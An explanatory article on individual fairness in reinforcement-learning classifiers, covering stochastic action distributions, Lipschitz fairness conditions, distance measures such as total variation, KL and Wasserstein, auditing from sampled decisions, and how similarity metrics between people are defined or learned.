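# Individual fairness in reinforcement-learning classifiers: constraining the action distributions that similar people receive

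## What is a reinforcement-learning classifier, and how can it be unfair to an individual?

Individual fairness is the requirement that a decision procedure treat similar people similarly. In machine learning, the procedure is often a classifier, a program that takes information about a person, such as income and debts, and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers learn by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program until its labels match the correct labels of past cases. A classifier can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program takes actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Some reinforcement-learning classifiers give each person a probability for every possible decision, then choose one at random according to those probabilities. An auditor can therefore compare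 two applicants' probabilities, and a designer can limit the difference when the applicants are alike, for instance when they differ only in ethnicity or sex.

### Labels as actions

Classification can be turned into reinforcement learning mostly by renaming its parts. The person's features become the state, which is the situation the program acts in, and the label becomes the action. The reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the rule that maps features to actions is the policy. If the policy draws its label at random, its expected reward for one person is the probability it gives to the correct label. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, calls the average of this probability over a dataset the expected accuracy. For example, a policy that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for one applicant and 0.6 for another has an expected accuracy of 0.7 over those two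 people.

In the simplest version, each person is a separate episode. *Scope Loss for Imbalanced Classification and RL Exploration* (2023) describes an episode of one step, in which the program sees a case, acts and receives a reward. If the program learns only the reward for the action it took, this is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler finds out only what the chosen arm pays. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) turns any labelled dataset into a contextual bandit by picking one of the k possible labels at random for each example and revealing the loss for that label alone. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, did something similar with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The program guessed the digit and found out only whether the guess was right.

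If a classifier with ten labels wrongly guesses "3", nine candidates remain. With two labels, a wrong "yes" means the answer was "no". A yes-or-no classifier therefore faces a real bandit problem only if something else hides the outcome, as happens in lending.

The other version presents the data as a sequence. Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, designed it for datasets in which one class is rare, such as cancer among mostly healthy patients. They shuffle the training data and show the program one sample at a time. The current sample is the state, the predicted class is the action, and the next sample is the next state. The reward for a rare case is +1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a common case, the rewards are +λ and −λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The method worked best when λ was the number of rare cases divided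 by the number of common ones, which would be 0.01 for 100 fraudulent claims and 10,000 honest ones. An episode ends when the samples run out or the program misclassifies a rare case.

Without that early ending, the best action at each step would be the one with the highest immediate reward, just as in the bandit, because labelling one patient has no influence on which patient comes next. With it, a mistake on a rare case forfeits every later reward. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, kept this rule in a COVID-19 screening classifier meant to narrow differences in error rates between ethnic groups.

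### Greedy choices and action distributions

The classifier of Lin and colleagues is value-based. It learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This policy assigns probability 1 to that action and 0 to all others. An applicant whose estimates are 0.51 for approval and 0.49 for refusal is therefore as certain to get a loan as one whose estimates are 0.99 and 0.01. During training, the program occasionally picks an action at random to gather experience, but this randomness doesn't depend on the applicant and is absent from the final greedy policy.

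A stochastic policy keeps the probabilities. The usual way to get them is the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

π(a | x) = exp(f_a(x)) / Σ_b exp(f_b(x))

Here x stands for the person's features, f_a(x) is the score that the network computes for action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose a lender's network gives an applicant a score of 2.2 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the approval probability is about 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the approval score were −1.4 instead, the exponentials would be about 0.25 and 1, and the probability would be about 0.2. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 5.2 and 3 would also give 0.9. The pair (0.9, 0.1) is this applicant's action distribution, and the program decides the application by drawing an action at random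 with these probabilities.

The two designs are easy to confuse because their networks are nearly identical. Lin and colleagues point out that their Q-network is an ordinary neural classifier without its final softmax layer, and that the layer can be put back after training. The outputs will then add up to 1 and look like probabilities. But if the deployed program still takes the top score, they are not applicants' chances of getting a loan. Anyone who audits action distributions therefore has to start from the rule the program uses to make decisions.

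### When there is a reason to use it

If the correct label of every past case is available, reinforcement learning is usually the worse choice. Osband trained the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in two ways at the same learning rate. Cross-entropy, the standard supervised loss, reached 62% expected accuracy. Policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning method, which moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, reached 4.2%. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because Osband computed the policy gradient exactly by summing over all labels.

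The cause is how each method weights its examples. Let p be the probability that the policy currently gives to the correct label. Policy gradient weights the example by p(1 − p) and cross-entropy by 1 − p. For a badly misjudged case with p = 0.01, the weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, so policy gradient barely changes the policy in the cases that need the most correction. In the MNIST bandit, Osband's modified policy gradient closed roughly half the gap between the ordinary version and supervised training, which had the labels.

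Decision-makers often lack complete labels, though. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, lists bail and hiring as further cases. A court that refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned without committing another offence, and a firm never sees the work of a candidate it turned down. Researchers call these selective labels. They resemble bandit feedback, except that one of the two actions reveals nothing.

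Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated what this does to a bank that trains on its own records. The bank needs borrowers to repay at least 70% of its loans. It first lends only to people above a cut-off on the FICO score, a widely used American credit score. It then fits a repayment model to the results and derives a new lending rule from the model. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more produced rules that were close to useless, however many loans the bank recorded. The records held no outcomes for people below the cut-off, so the model had to extrapolate to them and did so badly.

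Repeating the cycle may not help. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the recorded cases. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, with these algorithms, a bank that starts with too strict a rule never reaches the best cut-off if the rule makes no errors on those cases. They propose a stochastic policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, and train it with what is in effect a one-step policy gradient. The chance can be small. Instead of using randomness, the bank could approve every n-th applicant it would otherwise refuse.

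Some evidence from hiring suggests that this sort of exploration changes who gets selected. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Li and colleagues used a contextual-bandit algorithm to choose interview candidates from the records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. The algorithm increased the share of chosen candidates who were later hired, and it more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of those selected. Supervised models also improved the hiring rate but picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These results concern the make-up of the selected pool, and two candidates with the same CV could still have had very different chances under either method.

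Another good reason is that decisions change people's circumstances. A borrower who repays a loan comes back with a longer credit history, and one who defaults comes back with a worse score. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model lending as a process in which each decision changes the applicant's later features, which in turn affect the ability to repay. The decisions here form a real sequence, unlike those in the shuffled dataset, and a policy that considers only the next reward can harm the population in the long run.

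A classifier with few labels and full records does not need reinforcement learning just because its reward is not differentiable, though this is the most common argument for using it. Supervised training needs a differentiable loss, meaning that a small change in the program's output produces a small, calculable change in the loss. Many rewards are not differentiable. Policy gradient can still use them because it differentiates the policy's probabilities and uses the reward only as a multiplier. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses policy gradient for this reason to train a language model whose explanations should match its behaviour, where there are far too many possible texts to list. A loan classifier has only two actions. If the reward of each is known, the expected reward is the probability of approval times its reward plus the probability of refusal times its reward. That sum is differentiable in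 the probabilities even when the reward is not, so the classifier can be trained on it without sampling actions.

### Equal rates, unequal chances

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, that should not by itself change a decision. Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across the groups that the attribute defines. The statistic may be the approval rate, the share of correct decisions, or the approval rate among people who would repay. Individual fairness requires that two people who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar treatment.

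The two can come apart completely. Take a lender with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In each group half apply online and half by phone, and the channel has no bearing on repayment: the same share of people would repay in all four cells. The lender's stochastic policy gives these approval probabilities:

| | Online | By phone | Expected approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% |
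| Group B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 55% |

Both groups can expect 55 approvals. The approval rate among people who would repay is also 55% in both groups, so the stricter statistic doesn't reveal a problem either. Yet two online applicants, one from each group, can have the same income, the same debts and nearly identical credit histories, while the first has a 0.9 chance of a loan and the second a 0.2 chance. Among phone applicants the unfairness is reversed, so the group averages don't show either disparity.

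The numbers are invented, but *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes the same pattern. The paper, which most later research on individual fairness builds on, collects cases in which group rates match but the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" to a person. In one case, a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify excluding the minority later. A milder variant apparently occurs in hiring, where firms facing an audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

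A policy trained only to maximize reward can treat nearly identical applicants very differently, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a loan earns 0.3 units if the borrower repays and loses 0.7 if not. The expected profit from approving someone with probability p is then p × (repayment probability − 0.7). For an applicant whose repayment probability is 0.71, every increase in p adds a little profit, so the best p is 1. For an applicant at 0.69, every increase loses a little, so the best p is 0. Their repayment probabilities differ by only 0.02, yet the first applicant is certain to get a loan and the second is certain to be refused. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of case, in which two applicants with almost the same finances fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, the line where approving and refusing have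 equal expected reward. A softmax never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a trained policy may give the two applicants less extreme approval probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2.

The expected reward is a sum with one term per applicant, and no term compares two applicants. A network may give similar applicants similar scores because the same parameters process everyone, but maximizing the reward does not require this. Enforcing individual fairness therefore requires a separate condition on pairs of applicants.

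Dwork and colleagues proposed the condition that most later work uses. They treat a classifier as a mapping from people to probability distributions over outcomes, and they require that two people's distributions be no further apart than the people themselves are. Xue and colleagues add a multiplier L that sets how much the approval probability may change as applicants become less alike, with a smaller L making the rule stricter. The rule compares probabilities because single decisions can mislead. The two online applicants above have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. With independent draws, both would get loans 18% of the time and both would be refused 8% of the time, so about a quarter of the time the lender's decisions would not show the 0.7 gap in their probabilities. If the rule allowed a gap of 0.05 between applicants this similar, the lender could give them probabilities of 0.57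 and 0.53, or 0.9 and 0.86, or the same probability, but not 0.9 and 0.2.

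## How is the gap between two action distributions measured?

When the only actions are approve and deny, the gap between two people's action distributions is the difference between their approval probabilities. But many decisions have more than two possible actions. A lender may choose among several interest rates, and a hospital among several treatments, some of them scarce. The designer then has to choose a distance between whole distributions, and a policy can easily satisfy the fairness constraint under one distance and badly violate it under another.

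### The formal definition

Dwork and colleagues write M(x) for the distribution over outcomes that a classifier gives person x. They assume a similarity metric d, where d(x, y) is how far apart two people are for the purpose of the decision, and a distance D between distributions. The classifier is fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast the output may change as the input changes. With the multiplier L, and with π(· | x) standing for all the probabilities that the policy gives person x, the condition becomes

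D(π(· | x), π(· | y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Neither version is more general, because d can be rescaled to include L. If L is 0.5 and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their distributions may differ by at most 0.05. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the condition is equivalent to a kind of stability in which moving someone's features by at most ρ moves the prediction by at most Lρ. An auditor can therefore look for violations by editing a file slightly and checking how far the output moves.

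Dwork and colleagues require only that the function d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and puts everyone at distance 0 from themselves, so d doesn't have to be a strict metric. Two different people may also be at distance 0, in which case the policy must give them identical distributions. A policy that gives everybody the same distribution satisfies the condition for any d and any L, so a fair policy always exists, though it may be useless.

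The same inequality appears in reinforcement-learning theory unrelated to fairness. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a policy that satisfies it a Lipschitz policy, and *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) uses it in an analysis of safe control. In this setting, x and y are two states of a machine, and the condition rules out very different actions in nearly identical states.

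### Differences and ratios

The simplest choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

With two actions, if one person's approval probability is higher than another's, their refusal probability is lower by the same amount. The sum of the absolute differences therefore counts the gap twice, and the factor of one half corrects for this. Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) mostly uses this two-action form, as does *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which defines d as the straight-line distance between two people's features.

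Total variation is also the smallest possible chance that two people get different decisions, if the program may use the same random draw for both. Gibbs and Su (2002) list this property in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. Suppose the approval probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. The program draws one number between 0 and 1, approves the first applicant if it is below 0.9, and approves the second if it is below 0.2. The decisions differ when the number falls between 0.2 and 0.9, which happens 70% of the time.

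Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance based on ratios, which they think may be the better choice:

D∞(P, Q) = max_a |ln(P(a) / Q(a))|

This log-ratio distance is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability differs between the two distributions. A factor of 2 gives a distance of 0.69 and a factor of 10 gives 2.3, however small the probabilities are.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the same log-ratios but averages them, weighting each action by its probability under P:

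KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose one applicant has approval and refusal probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and another has (0.5, 0.5). The total variation distance is 0.10. The approval probabilities differ by a factor of 1.2 and the refusal probabilities by 1.25, so the log-ratio distance, which uses the larger factor, is ln 1.25, or 0.22. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or 0.02. The table also includes a pair that differs on a rare action, and a pair of applicants with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

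| Action distributions | Total variation | Log-ratio distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.001, 0.999) | 0.009 | 2.3 | 0.014 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.70 | 2.1 | 1.15 |

The rare-action pair has by far the smallest gap under total variation, almost 80 times smaller than the gap between the applicants at 0.9 and 0.2, but the largest under log-ratio distance. KL divergence is also small for this pair, because a factor of 10 carries little weight when the action has a probability of only 0.01.

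Two distributions can also be equally far from a third in total variation but not in KL divergence. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten options with the uniform one, which gives each option 0.1. One puts 0.6 on a single option and 0.1 on each of four others, while the other puts 0.2 on each of five. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences are 1.08 and 0.69, because total variation depends only on how much probability has moved, not on how concentrated it has become.

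### When a rare action matters

Suppose the rare action is a scarce treatment, and a hospital's policy gives it to one kind of patient with probability 0.01 and to a very similar kind with probability 0.001. Among 10,000 patients of each kind, the hospital can expect to treat 100 of the first and 10 of the second. A total variation limit of 0.05 easily permits this, and would even permit never treating the second kind. A log-ratio limit of 0.05 would forbid both policies. If one patient's probability is 0.001, the other's can be at most about 0.00105.

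Fraud flags have the same problem. If nobody's chance of a flag is above 1%, the total variation between any two people is at most 0.01. A limit of 0.05 therefore has no effect, even if the policy flags one ethnic group ten times as often as another.

Total variation is probably the better default, unless the rare action has serious consequences, in which case the log-ratio distance makes sense. The difference in expected benefit between two people is at most the total variation times the difference in value between the best action and the worst. If the treatment adds 20 years of life, a gap of 0.009 means the less favoured patient loses 0.18 years on average, or about two months, which seems worth preventing. If the action is sending out a free calendar, the same gap hardly matters, but the log-ratio distance is still 2.3. It would be 4.6 between probabilities of one in a million and one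 in a hundred million, where almost nobody is affected either way. A designer who uses total variation but is worried about one particular action can put a separate, tighter limit on its probability.

If one person has no chance of an action that another person might receive, the log-ratio distance between their action distributions is infinite. KL divergence is also infinite when P gives some probability to an action and Q gives it none. The total variation between the same two distributions may still be tiny.

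### When actions have an order

None of these distances depends on how different the actions are. Suppose a lender charges 5%, 6% or 12%. Applicant A gets these rates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, applicant B with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and applicant C with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total variation from A is 0.2 for both B and C, even though B is more likely than A to pay 6% while C is more likely to pay 12%.

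Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, captures this. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use total variation for categories and earth mover's distance for numbers. They explain the latter by treating one distribution as a mound of sand to be reshaped into the other. Each unit of sand is multiplied by the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any plan can achieve. Turning A's distribution into B's requires moving 0.2 of probability by one percentage point, so the distance between them is 0.2 points. C's distribution is 1.4 points from A's, because the same 0.2 has to move seven percentage points.

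The Wasserstein distance is easier to compute when actions lie on a single scale. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) uses it to compare the credit scores of two groups, and shows that it equals the gap in approval rates added up over every possible cut-off. The same sum works for two people's interest rates. A has a 0.3 chance of paying more than 5% and C has a 0.5 chance, so the gap is 0.2 for cut-offs from 5% to 6%. Their chances of paying more than 6% are 0.1 and 0.3, so the gap is also 0.2 from 6% to 12%. The distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.4 percentage points.

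In this example, the two expected rates also differ by 1.4, but Wasserstein distance depends on more than averages. An applicant who always pays 6% and one who is equally likely to pay 5% or 7% have the same expected rate, but their distributions are one point apart.

To use the Wasserstein distance, someone must also decide how far apart each pair of actions is. This is easy for interest rates but much harder if one of the actions is "refuse". If every pair of different actions is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

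### Properties that affect the choice

The value of L does not carry over from one distance to another. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the constraint has no effect on any two people with L · d(x, y) of 1 or more. Dwork and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the similarity metric then needs careful scaling, with similar people close to 0 and very different people close to 1. The log-ratio distance has no upper limit. If L · d is 0.7, total variation allows two applicants to have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The log-ratio distance allows each probability to differ by a factor of at most about 2. If one applicant's refusal probability is 0.1, the other applicant's can be at most about 0.2, which makes the second applicant's approval probability at least about 0.8. Wasserstein distance has the units of the action scale, so for the lender L would be in percentage points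 of interest per unit of distance between applicants.

Total variation, log-ratio distance and Wasserstein distance are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two distributions is never more than the distance by way of a third. KL divergence has neither property. For the rare-action pair it is 0.014 in one direction and 0.007 in the other. This asymmetry is a minor problem, because a rule that covers all ordered pairs limits the larger of the two values. The lack of a triangle inequality is more serious, because an auditor who checks only neighbouring applicants can't add up the results to limit the gap between distant ones. For example, the KL divergence is about 0.020 between approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.023 between 0.6 and 0.7, but it is 0.087 between 0.5 and 0.7, about twice the sum. Total variation does allow the auditor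 to add up the results. If each of four steps along a chain of applicants is at most 0.05, the two ends differ by at most 0.2.

Some inequalities connect the distances:

TV ≤ 1 − exp(−D∞) ≤ D∞

2 · TV² ≤ KL

The first line implies that any policy satisfying the log-ratio rule also satisfies the total variation rule with the same L and d. The converse is false, as the rare action shows. The second line turns a KL limit into a limit on the probability gap. A KL divergence of 0.005 guarantees a total variation of at most 0.05, while a KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees only that it is at most 0.10. Gibbs and Su also show that, for finite sets of actions, Wasserstein distance is at least total variation times the smallest distance between two actions, and at most total variation times the largest.

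A policy's output often goes through further processing. For example, a policy might assign applicants to risk bands, and a second program might turn those bands into loan offers. Dwork and colleagues show that limits on total variation and log-ratio still hold after any such post-processing, even if it is random, because it can reduce the differences between two distributions but cannot increase them.

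Wasserstein limits are more fragile. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) gives the general result that a map with a slope of at most K stretches the distance by a factor of at most K. A fee of $50 per percentage point turns a gap of 0.2 points into a harmless $10. But a cut-off can turn the same gap into opposite decisions. If one applicant always gets a rate of 6.9% and another always gets 7.1%, a rule that cancels every offer above 7% approves the first and refuses the second.

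Post-processing is guaranteed to preserve fairness only if the later step depends on nothing but the action. A loan officer who also reads the applicant's file can undo any guarantee. Dwork and Ilvento prove a related result for two fair advertising systems that compete for the same slot. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A grocery advertiser, which wins whenever both bid, has a legitimate reason to distinguish the two people and bids for one with probability 0.8 and for the other with probability 0.2. The two people then see the job advertisement with probabilities 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, a gap of 0.3, even though the job advertiser treated them identically.

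### The link to differential privacy

A program that publishes statistics about a database is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) writes this as a limit on the "max divergence" in both directions, which is the same as limiting the log-ratio distance to ε. Dwork and colleagues point out that this makes differential privacy a special case of their fairness condition, with databases in place of people and the distance between two databases equal to ε times the number of records in which they differ.

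The resemblance is even closer for metric differential privacy, a variant that Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) date to 2013 in *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy*. It lets the privacy limit grow with the distance between two inputs, so nearby inputs are harder to tell apart than distant ones. With people as the inputs and decisions as the outputs, this is individual fairness under the log-ratio distance. The fairness rule therefore also limits how much a decision reveals about who received it. If two applicants are within 0.05 of each other, seeing a decision can change an observer's odds on which of them received it by only about 5%.

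Privacy research also supplies a way to build such policies. The exponential mechanism gives each outcome a probability proportional to e raised to a score, as a softmax policy does. If no action's score differs by more than c between two people, the numerator and denominator of the softmax each change by a factor of at most e^c, so the log-ratio distance is at most 2c. A network whose scores change slowly with the features therefore satisfies the rule. Dwork and colleagues state the bound for their version without the factor of 2, but that bound can fail, for instance when most of the possible outcomes are clustered near one of the two people.

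### Estimating the gap from decisions

If a lender discloses its probabilities, an auditor can compute any of these distances with simple arithmetic. Outside auditors often don't have those probabilities. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors of language models' decisions can typically only submit queries and observe the answers. To estimate one person's action distribution this way, the auditor has to submit the same file many times and get a fresh random draw each time. Historical records usually hold only one decision per person, which isn't enough for an estimate because a single approval is compatible with almost any approval probability.

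Suppose there are two actions and the auditor makes n draws for each of two people with approval probabilities p and q. The standard error of the estimated gap is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The standard error of the estimated gap is largest when both probabilities are 0.5. With 800 draws per person, it is 0.025, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.05. If the rule allows a gap of 0.05, nearly every observed gap below 0.10 is too imprecise to show whether the true gap is within the limit. A margin of 0.01 requires about 19,000 draws per person. Testing many pairs also adds false alarms. With 800 draws per person, about 50 of 1,000 pairs with identical approval probabilities of 0.5 will show a gap of more than 0.05 by chance.

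The obvious way to estimate total variation is to count how often each person gets each action and plug these frequencies into the formula. This estimate also becomes more biased as the number of actions grows. The formula takes absolute values, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If two people have identical distributions, spread evenly over all the actions, the true distance is 0. With 800 draws for each person, however, the estimate averages about 0.02 with two actions, 0.06 with ten and 0.20 with a hundred. With ten actions and a limit of 0.05, a fair policy would on average appear to break the rule.

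Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, show that the plug-in method's worst-case error is on the order of √(k/n) for k actions and n draws, so the auditor needs many more draws than there are actions. They also construct a better estimator, which replaces the absolute value with a polynomial where two frequencies are too close to tell apart. Up to constant factors, it does as well with n draws as the plug-in method does with n ln n. A cruder remedy is to merge actions before looking at the data, for example into "any loan" and "no loan". Merging is a form of post-processing and can't increase the true distance, so a clear gap between the merged distributions shows that the full distance is at least as large.

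The log-ratio distance is much harder to estimate. If an action has probability 0.01 for one person and 0.001 for the other, an auditor who takes 800 draws for each can expect to see it 8 times for the first person and 0.8 times for the second. There is a 45% chance of not seeing it at all for the second person, which would make the estimated ratio infinite. More draws would fix this case, but the largest ratio may belong to an output so rare that the samples never include it. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee an estimate of ε from samples, however low the required precision and confidence. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, find that verifying a privacy guarantee with only black-box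 access takes too many queries to be feasible at the settings privacy researchers usually consider reasonable.

An auditor can enforce a log-ratio limit from sampled actions if the policy gives every action a known minimum probability, say 0.01, because the auditor then knows how many draws are enough to see each action. Otherwise the auditor needs the probabilities the program actually draws from. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which deals with group fairness, similarly notes that for classifiers that issue fixed decisions, tests based on richer outputs are substitutes for a test of the decisions and can give different answers.

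## Which people must be treated alike?

The fairness condition limits the gap between two people's action distributions to L · d(x, y), so it can't be applied until someone defines the distance d between them. The easiest approach is to compare each person only with a copy of their own file with the sensitive attribute changed. A designer can instead write or learn a similarity metric for the task, or use a causal model to estimate what the person would have been like as a member of another group. The choice of approach can greatly change who counts as a person's equal. For an exam candidate who scored 70, the equal in another group may have scored 70, 60 or 55.

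### Editing the sensitive attribute

Hu and Rangwala (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*, require that

D(P(Y | x, S = s), P(Y | x, S = 1 − s)) < ε

where Y is the decision, S is a sensitive attribute with two values, x stands for the person's other features and ε is a small tolerance. Their program contains two stochastic policies, one for men and one for women, and runs every applicant's features through both. It draws a woman's decision from the women's policy. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for accuracy, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two distributions.

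This definition amounts to a metric, although it is called metric-free because nobody has to judge how alike two different people are. Two files that differ only in the sensitive attribute are at distance 0, or nearly so. All other pairs are so far apart that the condition has no effect on them.

The test takes little work, since an auditor only has to change one field and rerun the program. The lender from the first section fails it, because its online applicants had approval probabilities of 0.9 in group A and 0.2 in group B. But changing a field the program doesn't read can't change the output, so a policy that doesn't use the attribute as an input always passes.

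Such a policy can still discriminate. Suppose a lender ignores ethnicity but approves people from the north of a city with probability 0.9 and people from the south with probability 0.2, although both repay equally well. If 90% of group A live in the north and 90% of group B live in the south, group A's expected approval rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, and group B's is 27%. Changing the ethnicity on any file would not change its approval probability, because the lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy, a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute. Lenders have deliberately used neighbourhood this way, a practice known as redlining.

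Deleting the obvious proxies may not be enough to hide a person's group membership. Dwork and colleagues point out that months of online activity can encode it in ways nobody has noticed. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so removing his own answer from the data would have hidden little. In *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) also warn against relying on such deletions for policies that learn from past decisions.

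A proxy can do harm even when it seems to be the most relevant feature available. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, discuss a program that allocates counselling calls to patients at risk of opioid misuse, based partly on how much pain they report. They cite research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. A program that doesn't use ethnicity may therefore underestimate these patients' pain and give them fewer calls from a live counsellor.

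The obvious remedy, adjusting Hispanic patients' reported pain upward, would make the policy fail the attribute-editing test, because changing "Hispanic" to "non-Hispanic" on a file would then change the result. A policy that corrects for discrimination can therefore fail the test even though a discriminatory one can pass. Dwork and colleagues give a similar case from recruitment, in which one group's most talented students go into engineering and another's go into finance. An employer that doesn't know applicants' groups and looks for the same degree in everyone will pick the wrong people from one group.

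Frauen and colleagues try to remove the proxies' information instead. They train one network to summarise a person's features and a second to predict the sensitive attribute from the summary, and they adjust the first until the second can't predict it. A policy that receives only the summary should then make decisions that are statistically independent of the attribute. This would stop the lender that decides by neighbourhood, but it is a group condition, which they describe as equivalent to equal approval rates. A lender that favoured people in odd-numbered houses would probably satisfy both this condition and the attribute-editing test, even if two neighbours with identical finances had very different chances of approval. Ruling out such a policy requires someone to specify which people count as alike despite their differences.

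### A similarity metric for the task

Dwork and colleagues want the metric d to depend on the decision, because two people may be nearly identical as borrowers but very different as patients. Ideally d would measure the true similarity for the task, but in practice they expect it to be society's best current approximation. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and want it to be public and open to revision.

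The lender would keep a lot of freedom even though it would not choose the metric. Using the same measure of creditworthiness, one company could aim a product at people with poor credit and another at people with good credit.

Some institutions already have something like a metric. Lenders use credit scores, and universities combine grades with test results. Dwork and colleagues also mention AALIM, a cardiology project that finds similar past patients from heart sounds, ultrasound videos and doctors' reports.

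A good metric need not treat these measurements as accurate. One argument for affirmative action is that a test score doesn't fully reflect the potential of people who had less access to good schools. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are similar to the strongest members of the rest of the population, even if their scores are lower. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing the distances between the groups to reflect this, while keeping the distances within each group mostly the same. To build such a metric, they suggest using machine learning to find distances within the general population, then having people who know the field match each member of the protected group to someone in that population.

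### Learning the metric from people

Few experts could write down d as a formula, so researchers have tried to infer it from simpler judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter mostly answers questions like "is the first applicant more similar to the second or the third?" and gives an actual distance in a few cases. The comparisons must all be correct.

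Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only comparisons and allow for mistakes. They assume that the true metric has the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

which statisticians call a Mahalanobis distance. K is a table of weights that determines how much each feature, and each pair of features together, counts towards the distance. Suppose income has weight 1, debt has weight 0.25, neighbourhood has weight 0, and there are no weights for pairs. Two applicants who are 0.1 apart in income and 0.2 apart in debt, in some standard unit, are then √(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04) = 0.14 apart, wherever they live.

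The experts answer more reliably when the answer is more obvious. The probability that an expert calls person i closer to person j than to person k is

1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)))

The expert answers correctly 73% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2, and 95% of the time if they are 1 and 4. The algorithm roughly estimates all the distances, then uses gradient descent to find the K that makes the experts' answers most likely. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true K as the number of people and steps grows, provided that the experts behave this way.

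Under this formula, the size of the distances depends on how often the experts make mistakes. If two panels agree about every comparison but one answers more consistently, the algorithm will give that panel larger distances. The same L would then permit larger gaps between applicants, for no good reason. Someone therefore has to set L separately, by asking how large a gap is acceptable for particular pairs.

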